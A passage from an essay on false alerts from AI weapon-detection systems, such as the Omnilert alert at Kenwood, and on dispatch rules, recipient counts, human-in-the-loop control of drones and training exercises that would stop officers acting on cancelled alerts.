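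*Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, recommends that cancellations go automatically into the police dispatch system and that dispatchers check whether an alert is still active before they send anyone. It also recommends that dispatchers tell officers when a call began with an AI alert, and that nobody else be able to revive a cancelled alert unless the people who cancelled it agree. These measures need no advance in AI and would probably have prevented what happened at Kenwood.

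The inspector general also recommended reviewing how many people receive each alert. At Kenwood, fifteen people did, ten of them in the police. If each recipient had an independent 5% chance of overlooking a cancellation, the chance that at least one would overlook it would be 54% with fifteen recipients and 23% with five. But if alerts went to fewer people, a real gun could go unnoticed when those few were busy, so it would be better to make the original image unusable once somebody has cancelled the alert.

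On the flooded road, a correction might never arrive. If an analyst at headquarters realises that the "rifles" are oars, she has to tell the patrol over radios that work half the time. This is a strong reason to keep an officer in the loop rather than on it, although the machine could not then defend the hospital while the link was down.

Police can test much of this before an emergency. They could send a false alert during an exercise, cancel it two minutes later, and count how many officers set off anyway. They could also plant wrong labels in a drone's feed and see how many the operators reject. Operators who, like the Patriot crews, have rarely seen a false alarm in training have little reason to expect one on duty.
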